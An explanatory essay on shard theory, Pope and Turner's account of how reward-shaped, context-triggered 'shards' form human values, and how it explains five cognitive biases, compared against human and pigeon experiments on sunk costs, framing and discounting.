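# How Shard Theory Explains Human Cognitive Biases

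## What shard theory claims and why it turns to biases

Shard theory is a proposal about what human values are and how people come to have them. According to the theory, a person's values are influences on decisions that past rewards built up over that person's life, and each is activated in particular circumstances. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out the theory in September 2022 in *The shard theory of human values*, an essay posted on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where researchers discuss AI safety. In part of the essay, Pope and Turner try to explain five cognitive biases, which are regular ways in which human choices depart from those of a consistent decision-maker.

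Both men had backgrounds in machine learning. Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University who worked on language processing. Turner had written a doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning and was by then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to the center's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). Their essay is part of *Shard Theory* (2022), a series by Pope, Turner and colleagues that opens with *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment*.

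That title gives the reason why people who work on AI would write about human values. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their makers or users want. Much of the early theory concerned learning agents that nobody had yet built, so there was little to check it against. Pope and Turner pointed out that humans are generally intelligent learners who already exist in large numbers. A child starts with a crude reward system and a brain that learns, and grows into an adult who cares about friends, dogs and the state of the neighbourhood. Humans are the only observed case of a learning process with this result, so they study how it happens in people to learn what might happen in machines.

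In a 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast on alignment research, Pope gave a weak and a strong reason for the project. The weak reason is that anyone who wants an AI to match human values should know what those values are and how they can change. The strong reason is that the best way to get such values into an AI may be to repeat the process that produced them in people. Pope compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly than a painter could, but a painter's copy also has brushstrokes and the smell of paint, which the photographer never thought to record. Pope worries about similarly missing features of human values that nobody has thought to write down.

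### Three assumptions about the brain

The theory assumes that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is *locally randomly initialized*. In machine learning, initialization is a network's state before training. Genes determine which regions exist and roughly how they connect, but the fine wiring within a region starts out close to random, and experience supplies nearly all of its content. Pope qualified this in the interview, saying that regions differ in how much the genome specifies and that some behaviour is innate, such as the heartbeat, probably the flinch from pain, and a tendency of the eyes to follow faces. He also said he was not defending a blank slate. Genes can make sugar more rewarding for one child than for another, which makes the first child more likely to favour sweets, but no gene contains the circuit for wanting ice cream.

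Pope and Turner also assume that the brain learns by *self-supervised prediction*. It predicts what it will sense next, compares the prediction with what it senses, and adjusts its wiring to reduce the error. The learning is "self-supervised" because nobody has to label the data. The brain makes predictions about both the body and its surroundings, on several timescales at once. One circuit may be predicting the next second of vision while another predicts illness. This process builds a world model, the brain's learned picture of how things are and what will follow from an action.

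Prediction alone would give a child knowledge but no aims, which come from *reinforcement learning*. The genome specifies simple reward circuits that respond to crude signals such as sugar on the tongue. When one of these circuits fires, the brain strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, making them more likely in similar circumstances later. This is called a reinforcement event, and credit assignment is the process that selects which thoughts and actions to strengthen. Signals that reliably precede a reward can come to reinforce behaviour on their own. Pope's example is a dog trainer who makes a sound before each treat until the sound works as a reward.

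The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked Pope whether prediction and reinforcement were the whole of human learning. Pope answered that they were most of it, and that the rest included the layout of the brain and the noise in its neurons. To support this view, he cited a series of fifteen posts by the researcher Steven Byrnes and the similarity to how developers train language models, which is mostly through prediction with a little reinforcement added.

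### From sugar to a juice-shard

Pope and Turner explain how a value grows with the example of a baby and a pouch of juice. At first the baby moves more or less randomly. Eventually some juice reaches its tongue, the sugar circuit fires, and credit assignment strengthens whatever computations were running in the brain just before. If the baby had seen the pouch and reached for it, the strengthened computation is in effect a reflex to grab a juice pouch when one is in front of it.

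The selection mechanism can be very crude. *Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022), an overview, suggests that a primitive reward circuit could plausibly reinforce every computation from the last thirty seconds except those that were already running before then. This rule also strengthens irrelevant twitches, but they gain little over time because they do not reliably lead to the next reward, while reaching for the sweet thing gains with each success. Udell's example gives the baby a lollipop instead of juice and shows how reflexes link up. If crying brings an adult who holds the lollipop close, the baby sees it and reaches for it by reflex, and the sugar then reinforces both the crying and the reaching.

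Meanwhile, prediction has been improving the baby's world model. The baby comes to represent a juice pouch that is out of sight, behind it or in a cupboard. A reflex that once needed the sight of juice can now respond to knowing where juice is, so the baby turns round or crawls to it. The baby has also learned what its own movements lead to, because predicting their effects is part of predicting what it will see. Simple planning is then a short step away. When the baby acts on a thought such as "this movement will bring the juice into view" and gets juice, reward strengthens that habit of thought too.

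By this stage the child has a juice-shard. Pope and Turner use *shard* to mean a set of contextually activated computations that grew out of similar past reinforcement events and now influence decisions. The grabbing, the turning round and the planning all belong to the juice-shard because sugar from juice reinforced them. Other rewards produce other shards. CHAI gives the example of a person whose reward circuitry responds to a friend's smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit or to tell a joke, and a "friendship-shard" begins to form.

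Several shards may be active at once, but the child can carry out only one plan at a time. A baby who kept turning between the juice and a friendly adult would reach neither. Pope and Turner describe shards as settling such conflicts through a kind of bidding. A *bid* is an active shard's push for or against a plan under consideration. The juice-shard bids for plans that the world model predicts will end in drinking juice, and the strength of the bids decides which plan the child follows.

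Pope and Turner call this account of how shards form speculative. In the interview, Pope distinguished between coming up with plans and judging them. When Filan asked whether any given shard could do both, Pope declined to say because he knew of no evidence that would decide it.

### Context, reward and the limits of a shard

In shard theory, *context* means the mental inputs that reach a brain circuit at a given moment, not the outside situation. If two children stand before the same closed cupboard and only one remembers the juice inside, only that child's juice-shard has anything to respond to. A train of thought can also be a context. Pope described shards that become active when a person notices their own thinking turning rude, and that steer the next thought in a kinder direction.

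A shard is strongest in contexts similar to those where reward strengthened it. Turner's research page, a retrospective on his website, gives the example of a friend called Bill. The circuits that incline someone to look after Bill mostly formed when Bill was visible, so they are more likely to fire when the person sees him than when his name comes up in conversation. Turner expects people in general to care more about those they can see.

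The juice-shard aims at juice, not at the reward that created it. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives the example of someone eating pizza with friends, who has been thinking that the shop is nearby and that the evening will be fun. When the taste triggers reward, credit assignment can strengthen those thoughts. It can't strengthen thoughts about reward circuitry unless the person was having some, and a baby has none because it does not know that it has a reward system. Pope compares reward to a chisel that shapes the values. On this account, the juice-shard would not bid for a plan to stimulate the sugar circuit with an electrode, because the plan involves no juice.

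Turner concludes in a note to the essay that people care modestly about pleasure, because most of them, if they had to choose, would take the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. In a follow-up, he says that his argument still seems to fit humans, who value their friends long before they hear of a reward system. He no longer endorses it for language models, which are trained on text that discusses reward before reinforcement learning begins.

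Although shards are said to bid, Pope and Turner say that most are not full subagents, because they lack their own world model and their own space in which to think. In their account, shards range from if-then reflexes to computations that can consult the world model and steer towards a distant result, and the typical shard is an optimizer only in the sense that a thermostat is. Udell attributes somewhat more capability to the largest shards. He describes a small shard as little more than a triggered sequence of movements, but thinks that an adult's large shards are capable enough for game theory to apply to them, as if they were parties to a negotiation.

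### The fixed agent and the five biases

Economists and decision theorists often describe choice by means of an expected-utility agent. Such an agent has a function $U$ that assigns a number to every possible outcome $o$, and it picks the action $a$ for which

$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

is largest, where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of the outcome given the action. New surroundings may bring new information and so change $P$. They leave $U$ as it was, because the agent's preferences do not depend on context. In a mind made of shards they do: what a person sees or thinks about at the moment of choice affects how much juice, or health, or Bill, counts in the decision.

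Shard theory can explain why some people keep Oreos out of reach to avoid eating them, an example Filan raised in the AXRP interview. An agent with one fixed utility for Oreos and another for fitness would weigh the two and either eat or not, and Pope saw no reason for it to hide the packet from itself. Hiding the packet makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates one shard and thinking about health in general activates others, because it keeps the Oreo-shard from influencing later decisions. Udell gives a similar example of a student who turns down a lucrative career in corporate law for fear of becoming more selfish. An agent whose utility function could never change would have no reason for that fear.

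The proponents disagree about how deep the contrast goes. Udell regards shards as the form a utility function takes in a brain too small to hold a complete one, and thinks that shards that bargained perfectly would come close to maximizing a blend of their aims. Pope said in 2023 that he had once believed something like this but had come to think the bargaining would take too much computation, since the shards would have to foresee every context the person would encounter.

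Pope and Turner apply the theory to these five biases:

- Scope insensitivity is a willingness to pay that rises far less than in proportion to the number helped, as when a donor gives twenty dollars to feed one family and twenty-five to feed a hundred.
- Projection bias means choosing for one's future self as if present tastes would last, like the hungry shopper who buys far too much food for the week.
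- The sunk cost effect is the tendency to persist in a course of action because of what one has already spent on it; people sit through a dull film because they paid for the ticket.
- Time inconsistency is a preference between two dated rewards that reverses as both move further away. Someone may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.
- A framing effect is a change in choice caused by a change in how someone describes the same options: yoghurt sells better as "95% fat-free" than as "5% fat".

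Some of these biases are harder than others to explain in an expected-utility agent. Such an agent could be insensitive to scope because each additional family mattered less to it, but it is much harder to see why it would sit through the film.

Pope and Turner conjecture that many biases are "convergent artifacts" of how experience trains people and of the dynamics among their shards. By an artifact they mean a by-product that natural selection did not produce for its own sake. It is convergent if people with quite different upbringings develop it anyway, because they share the same kind of reward circuits and the same way of learning. The obvious alternative is that evolution built each bias into the brain separately. Turner had already argued against this in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), on the ground that genes cannot locate a learned concept in an individual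 brain. If he is right, Pope and Turner have to explain each bias through the same learning process that taught the baby to reach for juice.

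## How the theory derives each bias

To explain a bias, Pope and Turner ask which past rewards built the shards involved and how closely the present situation resembles the situations in which those rewards occurred. Some of their explanations are only a few sentences long and leave out a step.

The genome's role has to be simple. *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* lists circuits that Turner thinks genes cannot build, including one that detects when a person perceives a sunk cost and one that detects that a decision involves probabilities and then produces the framing effect. Genes can, however, attach a reward circuit to the nerve cells that carry signals out of the retina, because those cells are in a predictable place. Turner's example of such a circuit is a crude detector for cute faces.

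### Scope insensitivity

Pope and Turner cover scope insensitivity in a discussion of altruism, which begins with a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer. Someone passes a drowning child and can save the child, but would ruin a pair of shoes. Pope and Turner suppose that most people would save the child, though they looked briefly for a study confirming this and found none. Few of these people send the price of the shoes to save a child far away.

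To explain the difference, shard theorists guess that humans have an inborn reward circuit that responds to smiles, and perhaps an inborn tendency to look at things with large eyes. Suppose someone helps a lost child find its parents at a fair, and the child smiles. The smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to helping. After many such occasions the person has a child-shard, which favours making children happy and keeping them safe. Because most of those occasions happened face to face, seeing a child in trouble activates the shard strongly. Knowing that a particular child exists activates it less, and knowing that people are suffering somewhere activates it less still.

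So far this explains only why people give little to distant strangers. Scope insensitivity concerns how their giving changes with the number of people helped. A donor who gave one cent per distant child would be stingy but fully sensitive to scope, since she would give a hundred times as much for a hundred times as many children. Pope and Turner come closer to explaining scope insensitivity when they observe that past helping was mostly one-on-one as well as face to face. A person has often helped one child but never ten thousand, so reward has had little chance to strengthen a habit of caring in proportion to the number, and a larger figure on a page adds little activation.

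A donor can use their world model to work out that a hundred families need a hundred times as much food as one, but the answer has little effect on the shard's bid. Pope and Turner therefore doubt that the bias arises because people "can't multiply".

They suggest that willingness to pay might rise roughly as a logarithm. The donor who gives $20 to feed one family and $25 to feed a hundred would fit the formula

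$$W(n) = 20 + 2.5\log_{10} n,$$

where $n$ is the number of families. She would give $30 to feed ten thousand, whereas giving in proportion would cost her $200,000. But nothing in the explanation implies a logarithm. It would fit equally well if she gave $20 whatever the number, or gave less to a crowd than to a single family she had met. All that Pope and Turner derive is that willingness to pay need not follow a straight line.

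### The sunk cost effect

On Pope and Turner's account, two things help keep a person watching a dull film. The shards active at that moment probably favour what she is already doing. Concrete benefits also activate shards more than imagined ones do, and the film is in front of her, while she has to imagine being home in bed.

Turner says he is similarly more inclined to make plans with friends when he is already with them. Spending time with them was fun in the past, and that reward strengthened his decisions to keep spending time together. Being with them again is the context most like those occasions, so the inclination is strongest then.

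A small calculation shows how a change of context could reverse a choice. Pope and Turner give no formula for combining bids, so the rule and numbers here are an invented illustration and not part of their theory. Let $a_i(c)$ be the activation of shard $i$ in context $c$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $b_i(p)$ be the strength of its bid for plan $p$ when fully active. The support for the plan is then

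$$S(p) = \sum_i a_i(c)\,b_i(p),$$

and the person follows the plan with the most support.

Suppose a tired woman can either watch a mediocre film or go home and rest. Her film-shard bids 2 for watching and her rest-shard bids 4 for resting. Before the film starts, their activations are 0.5 and 0.6. Watching gets 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 and resting gets 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so she would rather go home, but a friend persuades her to stay for the beginning. Midway through, the film-shard's activation has risen to 0.9 and the rest-shard's has fallen to 0.3. With the same bids as before, watching now gets 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and resting gets 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so she stays without any persuasion.

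This explanation leaves out the price of the ticket, which is a serious gap. The two factors would make a viewer who got in free just as likely to stay, so they explain a broader reluctance to switch activities. To explain why the money matters, the theory would need something like a shard against waste, activated by the memory of paying. That shard might have formed from childhood scoldings over unfinished dinners. It is easy to imagine, but Pope and Turner do not propose it.

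Concreteness also doesn't always favour staying. A hard seat and heavy eyelids are concrete too, and they should activate the rest-shard. Pope and Turner suggest that the two factors contribute to the effect but don't completely explain it, and they mention a pigeon experiment whose results seem to count against the two factors.

### Projection bias

Suppose a person chooses today between fruit and a candy bar for a later meal. Her current hunger strongly affects her choice. Economists usually explain this as a forecasting error, in which someone who has just eaten underestimates how much she will want the candy bar later.

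Pope and Turner reject that explanation because many adults know they will crave the candy bar later. They think a person who has just eaten is more likely to choose fruit because her craving-shards are barely active, while the shards involved in deliberation are more active and bid for fruit. If she makes the same choice while hungry, her craving-shards are strongly active and bid for candy, even though the meal is still some way off. The same process would explain why a hungry shopper buys too much for the week.

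Pope and Turner's story about the baby and the juice suggests why hunger has so much control over these shards, though they do not spell this out when they discuss projection bias. In the story, the sugar circuit produces reward only when the baby is hungry, so hunger signals were among the brain's inputs whenever sugar strengthened the juice-shard. A context without those signals is less like the ones in which the shard was strengthened, so the shard is less active in it.

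It is harder to see why knowing about future hunger does not have the same effect as being hungry. The thought "I'll be starving by then" is a mental input, so it is also part of the context. Pope and Turner's explanation works only if this thought activates the craving-shards much less than hunger does. That is plausible and matches their claim that seeing a child in trouble has more effect than knowing about one, but they do not argue for it separately.

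A researcher could test the two explanations by asking people to predict their later craving as well as choose what they will eat. If projection bias comes from bad forecasts, people who have just eaten should underestimate the craving. If Pope and Turner are right, people could predict it accurately and still choose fruit. That choice may not be a mistake, because they may be choosing what they think they ought to eat.

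### Framing effects

Framing gets only a few sentences in the essay. Changing the context of a question can change which shards are active, and so how people answer. In the yoghurt example, the words "95% fat-free" might activate a shard that favours healthy food, while "5% fat" might activate one that avoids fattening food.

Pope and Turner give the example that people hesitate to drink from a cup labelled "poison", even if they put the label there themselves. Someone who did this knows the drink is harmless, but according to shard theory, the word on the label still activates a shard that bids against drinking.

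This explanation is missing the past reinforcement it starts from, because very few people have learned to avoid poison by drinking it. They learned from warnings, stories and the reactions of adults. The essay explicitly postpones the question of how people pick up values from their culture or by imitation, along with the topic of learned reinforcers, such as the sound that a dog trainer pairs with treats. A parent's alarmed voice could be a learned reinforcer that discourages behavior, which would let the theory account for the shard without anyone drinking poison.

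The framing explanation is also hard to reconcile with the juice-shard example. As the baby's world model improved, the shard came to respond to juice that the baby merely knew about. If an adult's shards respond to what the world model represents, two descriptions of the same yoghurt should have the same effect on anyone who notices that they are equivalent. The theory can explain a difference only if the shards respond to the wording itself as well as to the person's knowledge of what is in the pot. The definition of context as mental inputs allows for this, but Pope and Turner do not say how much the wording counts, so the theory alone does not predict which changes of wording will change a choice.

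### Time inconsistency

Some shoppers go out of their way to avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket. Pope and Turner explain this the same way Pope explained hiding the Oreos. At the entrance to the shop, with no sweets in view, the sweet-shard is only weakly active. Shards that can plan ahead, such as one that favours health, bid for a route that avoids activating it more strongly.

In *Shard Theory*, Udell gives a similar explanation of people who alternate between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars. A coalition of shards keeps an alcoholic shard inactive by steering the person away from anything to do with alcohol. When the person encounters a reminder, the alcoholic shard activates and takes over. Udell attributes this behaviour to poor negotiation among the shards.

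A rival theory also predicts such detours. *It will be worth it, in the end* (Newall and Peacey, 2026) traces this theory to George Ainslie's observation that animals, like people, tend to prefer the larger of two rewards when both are distant and the smaller when it is close. Ainslie proposed that they discount hyperbolically, meaning a reward loses value quickly over the first stretch of delay and more slowly after that. He also saw some animals learn to commit themselves in advance to the larger reward. A shopper who knows that she discounts this way has a good reason to avoid the sweets aisle.

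Under hyperbolic discounting, how tempting the sweets are depends on how soon she could eat them, whereas in shard theory it depends on how closely the situation resembles those in which sweets were rewarding before, and seeing them is a large part of that resemblance. The theories therefore make different predictions about sweets in a closed tin on the kitchen table. Because the sweets are only seconds away, hyperbolic discounting predicts that they will be about as tempting as sweets in a glass jar. On the shard account, they should be less tempting because she can't see them.

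Pope and Turner's other example involves money. Someone chooses between $500 today and $505 tomorrow, and then between $500 in 365 days and $505 in 366 days. People tend to take the $500 in the first case and the $505 in the second. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* gives the two standard formulas for how the value $V$ of a reward of size $A$ falls with delay $D$:

$$V = Ae^{-kD} \quad \text{(exponential)} \qquad\qquad V = \frac{A}{1+kD} \quad \text{(hyperbolic)}$$

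The constant $k$ sets how steeply the value falls. Under exponential discounting, each extra day of delay reduces the value by the same percentage. The table compares an exponential discounter, for whom a reward loses 2% of its value per day, and a hyperbolic discounter with $k = 0.02$.

| Reward | Exponential value | Hyperbolic value |
|---|---:|---:|
| $500 today | $500.00 | $500.00 |
| $505 tomorrow | $494.90 | $495.10 |
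| $500 in 365 days | $0.314 | $60.2 |
| $505 in 366 days | $0.310 | $60.7 |

The exponential discounter takes the $500 both times, because waiting another day always reduces a reward's value by 2% and the extra $5 adds only 1%. For the hyperbolic discounter, an extra day also reduces the value by about 2% at first, but when the reward is already a year away, it reduces the value by only about 0.24%, so the extra $5 is worth the wait. With these numbers, the preference switches when the smaller reward is 50 days away.

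The exponential formula can still fit these choices if the smaller, sooner reward has a higher $k$ than the larger, later one, but then the same person needs two discount rates. A single exponential rate also implies, strangely, that anyone impatient enough to turn down the extra $5 for a day's wait would value $500 in a year at no more than about $13 today.

The review *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* reports that hyperbolic curves fit people's choices between delayed rewards so well that Ainslie and others have suggested the brain may use hyperbolic discounting to make them. Pope and Turner doubt this. They think that people may not calculate a discount at all, and that the curve may be a superficial regularity in choices that shards produce. Taking an immediate reward and waiting for a later one have different histories of reinforcement. If "$500 today" activates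 different shards from "$500 in a year", people could make choices that fit the hyperbolic formula without using anything like it.

Pope and Turner admit that they can't satisfactorily explain why the two offers would activate different shards, although they strongly suspect that a good explanation exists. This is the most important missing step in their account, because without it they have shown only that shard theory is consistent with the switch.

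A reader of the essay suggested that reliability might explain the preference for immediate rewards. You nearly always get the cake someone offers you now, but a colleague who promises to bring a better one tomorrow may forget or fall ill. Reward would therefore have more consistently strengthened the tendency to take what is on offer than the tendency to wait for what someone has promised. This fits the money example quite well, because a year in advance both sums are only promises, so people can choose the larger one. The reader added that people who grew up with very reliable adults should be more willing to wait for the larger reward.

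Turner replied that shards don't usually predict reward, since past rewards only shaped them. In his version, the cake-shard contains habits such as being more likely to eat cake when one sees it, so visible cake is more tempting. The reader agreed, adding that if an operation made someone dislike cake, their cake-shard would still push them to eat it until enough disappointing slices had weakened the shard. But visibility doesn't explain the choice between sums of money, because $500 today is no easier to see on a questionnaire than $505 tomorrow.

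Newall and Peacey's model also produces preference reversals without hyperbolic discounting. In their model, people imagine the future step by step from the present, discount rationally up to the point they reach, and ignore anything beyond it. Newall and Peacey also assume that imagining the whole of the coming month takes more attention than imagining the same month next year. When both rewards are far away, a person is therefore more likely to look far enough ahead to take the larger one into account. As the rewards get closer, she may stop short of the larger one and choose the smaller.

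The model supports Pope and Turner's point that a hyperbolic pattern need not come from a hyperbolic calculation, but it gives no particular support to shards. In it, a person has one set of preferences and doesn't look far enough ahead. Newall and Peacey therefore recommend thinking further into the future, whereas the shopper who avoids the sweets aisle is trying not to see the sweets.

Pope and Turner think this matters for inferring human preferences from human choices, which is one proposed way of teaching an AI system what people want. A designer might assume that people discount hyperbolically, estimate $k$ from their behaviour, and correct for the discounting to find out what they really value. If people are not discounting, the correction may be wrong. The same shopper could seem patient while planning her route round the supermarket and impatient in front of the sweets, and the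 designer couldn't tell from either estimate of $k$ how much she cares about her health.

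## What experiments on people and animals show

Psychologists had run experiments on the sunk cost effect, framing and scope insensitivity for decades before Pope and Turner wrote their essay. None of these experiments tested shard theory, so any comparison between their results and the theory is an inference.

### Sunk costs in people

Pope and Turner's two factors, the pull of the current activity and the stronger effect of concrete benefits, leave out how much a person has spent. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer tested whether this amount matters by varying the price of a season ticket at Ohio University's theatre. The first sixty buyers came to the window ready to pay $15, and the seller randomly charged them full price or gave them a discount of $2 or $7. Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who had bought as couples, then counted the colour-coded ticket stubs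 from each performance.

Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those who got the $2 discount and 3.29 for those who got the $7 discount. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and these differences were not statistically significant.

The two shard factors can't explain the early difference. A subscriber deciding whether to go out on a winter evening is not in the middle of a play, and the play is no more concrete to someone who paid $15 than to someone who paid $8. But the experiment is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Each group had fewer than twenty people, and neither difference would have been significant on the usual two-tailed test. They were significant only on one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Oddly, a $2 discount also reduced attendance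 as much as a $7 one.

A questionnaire by Arkes and Blumer isolates price better. Students imagined they had two identical TV dinners in the oven, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, when a guest cancelled. They had to eat one and throw the other away. Sixty-six students had no preference, 21 chose the $5 dinner and two chose the $3 dinner. The dinners were equally hot and equally near, so only the price could favour the $5 one.

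Another of their questionnaires is less convincing. Students imagined having paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. When they learned that the trips were on the same weekend, 33 of 61 chose Michigan. But nearly the same proportion of other students, 44 of 86, chose Michigan when they imagined winning a choice between the same trips for free. Perhaps some of these students took the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

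Arkes and Blumer think people persist because stopping would mean admitting that they had wasted money. Arkes and Peter Ayton developed this idea in 1999, arguing that adults learn a sensible rule, "don't waste", and apply it too widely. In *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, Zhu and Feldman repeated three of Arkes's later studies of waste with 659 people. The paper is a registered report, which means a journal reviewed the plan before they collected data. They describe two of the three replications as successful. In one of these, participants rated minimizing waste as the most important reason for their choice.

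The other main explanation comes from *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of risky choice. In this account, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Arkes and Blumer illustrate this with an example from the economist Richard Thaler. Two friends have tickets to a football game. One got his ticket for free, and the other paid $12. When a blizzard begins, only the one who paid still wants to go.

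Suppose that losing $x$ dollars causes $\sqrt{x}$ units of pain and that sitting in the snow is as bad as losing $13. (These numbers are invented.) For the man with the free ticket, going causes $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.6$ units of pain. His friend already feels $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$ units from paying $12 for his ticket. If the friend goes, his total rises to $\sqrt{12+13} = 5$, so the snow adds only about 1.5. If each of them would get 2.5 units of enjoyment from the game, the friend goes and the man with the free ticket stays at home.

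Both explanations imply that the amount spent affects attendance, but both also imply that the $7 discount should have reduced attendance more than the $2 one. Shard theory would make much the same predictions about adults as Arkes and Ayton do if it included a shard against waste.

Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell ran a more recent experiment with real money, reported in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (2020). People counted letters in blocks of Latin text to earn a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning $10. They were then unexpectedly offered a swap for a ticket with a 20% chance of the same prize. Of the 268 people who had earned their ticket, 23% kept it, compared with 7% of the 197 people who had received the same ticket without working for it. The second figure measures the *endowment effect*, a tendency to value something more because one already owns it. On these numbers, the endowment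 effect accounts for about a third of the decisions to keep an earned ticket, and having worked for the ticket accounts for most of the rest.

People made this choice after they had finished counting letters, so the first of Pope and Turner's factors can explain little of it. Any difference in concreteness between the two tickets was also the same for people who had worked and people who hadn't, unless working for a ticket makes it seem more real, which Pope and Turner do not suggest.

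### Sunk costs in pigeons

If the sunk cost effect came only from a cultural rule against waste, animals should not show it. Arkes and Ayton concluded in 1999 that they don't, but later experiments found evidence that pigeons sometimes do. Pigeons are also well suited to testing an explanation based on past reinforcement, because an experimenter can control which actions bring them food.

Navarro and Fantino (2007), in *The Role of Discriminative Stimuli in the Sunk Cost Effect*, describe an experiment of this kind that they published in 2005. A pigeon pecked a key for food without knowing how many pecks it would need. The number was 10 on half the trials, 40 on a quarter, 80 on an eighth, and 160 on an eighth. At any time the bird could peck an escape key to start a new trial. After 10 pecks without food, it needed another 70 on average, compared with 45 for a new trial, so its best policy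 was to escape.

All four birds escaped every time when the food key changed colour after the tenth peck, but three of the four persisted on nearly every trial when the colour stayed the same. Navarro and Fantino found a similar but weaker pattern in students who pressed computer keys for imaginary money. In their second session, the students persisted on 57% of the relevant trials without colour changes and 35% with them.

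Shard theory fits this result fairly well. Pecking a white key had often brought food, so a key that stays white keeps the bird in the context where reward strengthened pecking, and a red key takes it out of that context. Navarro and Fantino's simpler explanation is that animals and people persist when they can't tell that their prospects have worsened. That makes the unsignalled version a poor match for the human bias, because someone watching a dull film knows that it is dull.

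Fujimaki and Sakagami (2016), in *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, made the same criticism and tried to create the bias in birds that could tell which option was better. In their third experiment, pigeons chose between a key that needed two pecks and another that needed five or six. With no special training, they chose the key that needed more pecks less than 10% of the time, even after ten pecks at its colour. Those ten pecks were a true sunk cost because they did not reduce the remaining work.

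Fujimaki and Sakagami then added trials in which pecking the high-effort colour ten times, and then five or six times more, brought six seconds of food instead of the usual three. After this training, three of the four birds chose the high-effort key more often when they had just made ten pecks at its colour, but not when they had made none. An explanation based on past reinforcement should predict this, because the birds faced the same choice as before and only their history had changed. But the effect was small. None of the birds chose the high-effort key even half the time, and two earlier experiments with similar training but shorter feeding had failed to produce the effect. Fujimaki and Sakagami call their work preliminary.

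Experience can also reduce persistence. In *Providing a reinforcement history that reduces the sunk cost effect*, Macaskill and Hackenberg (2012) used the escape-key task with longer requirements. Some of their pigeons persisted even when doing so took 99 extra pecks per feeding. The experimenters then gave these birds a version in which escaping had a much larger advantage. Once the birds had learned to escape, they persisted less in some of the conditions where they had often persisted before.

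### The result Pope and Turner concede

Pope and Turner admit that one pigeon result, from the "uncorrelated condition" of a fourth experiment, seems contrary to their explanation. Their description matches an experiment in *Sunk Cost*, by Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe. The pigeons could get food by pecking a green key 30 times or a red key 10 times. On half of the trials, a bird began on green, the experimenters interrupted it partway, and it then chose between returning to green and switching to red. For four birds, the correlated group, the pecks they had already made counted towards the 30.

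| Pecks already made on green | Pecks left on green | Pecks needed on red | Choices of green |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 76.5% |
| 15 | 15 | 10 | 87.8% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 95.8% |

In the first two rows, the birds usually stayed, even though they would have eaten sooner by switching. When they had made no pecks on green, they preferred red. Because pigeons also tend to stay with what they have started, Pattison and colleagues doubt that the human bias is merely a "don't waste" rule applied too widely.

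Another four birds were in the uncorrelated group. They made the same 0, 10, 15 or 20 pecks on green, but the number still needed was chosen at random from 10, 15, 20 or 30, regardless of how many they had already made. All four strongly preferred red, no matter how many times they had pecked on green.

Pope and Turner don't explain why this is a problem for them, but the likely reason is that the birds in both groups had been doing the same thing and had the same two keys in front of them when they chose. If the active shards favour whatever an animal is already doing, both groups should have tended to return to green.

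Differences in the remaining work do not explain the result either. The uncorrelated birds refused a green key that needed 18.75 more pecks on average, while the correlated birds, after 10 pecks, usually returned to one that needed 20 more. Pattison and colleagues consider loss aversion as an explanation, but it has the same problem as Pope and Turner's explanation, because the uncorrelated birds had just as many pecks to lose.

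The groups' training differed. For the correlated birds, every peck on green had brought food one peck closer, so reward could have strengthened a habit of finishing what they had started. The uncorrelated birds had no such pattern to learn from. This explanation keeps shard theory's general claim that past reinforcement shapes present choices, but it drops the idea that being in the middle of an activity is enough to make an animal continue. An ordinary theory of reinforcement learning would suggest the same explanation without shards.

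### Framing

The best-known framing experiment is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by Tversky and Kahneman. They asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option. Other students read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

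The effect has held up well in replications. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 participants across 36 samples and found the effect again at roughly half its original size.

Prospect theory predicts which way the answers will shift. If the value of saving $x$ lives rises as $\sqrt{x}$, saving 200 for certain is worth about 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 8.2. If the pain of $x$ deaths rises in the same way, 400 certain deaths count as 20 units of pain, while a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths counts as about 16.3. People should therefore prefer the certain option when they think about lives saved and the gamble when they think about deaths.

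Shard theory predicts only that the answers may differ. The phrase "400 people will die" could activate a shard that bids against letting people die, which would push people towards the gamble. But the gamble's description mentions 600 deaths, which could activate the same shard more strongly and push them away from it. Pope and Turner give no rule for deciding between these explanations, so the theory could also have accommodated the students' answers if they had shifted in the opposite direction.

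People may also understand the two versions slightly differently. David Mandel found in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014) that most people took "200" to mean "at least 200", and that the effect vanished when the question specified exact numbers. In that case, much of the effect would come from how people understand the options, and neither prospect theory nor shards would be needed to explain it.

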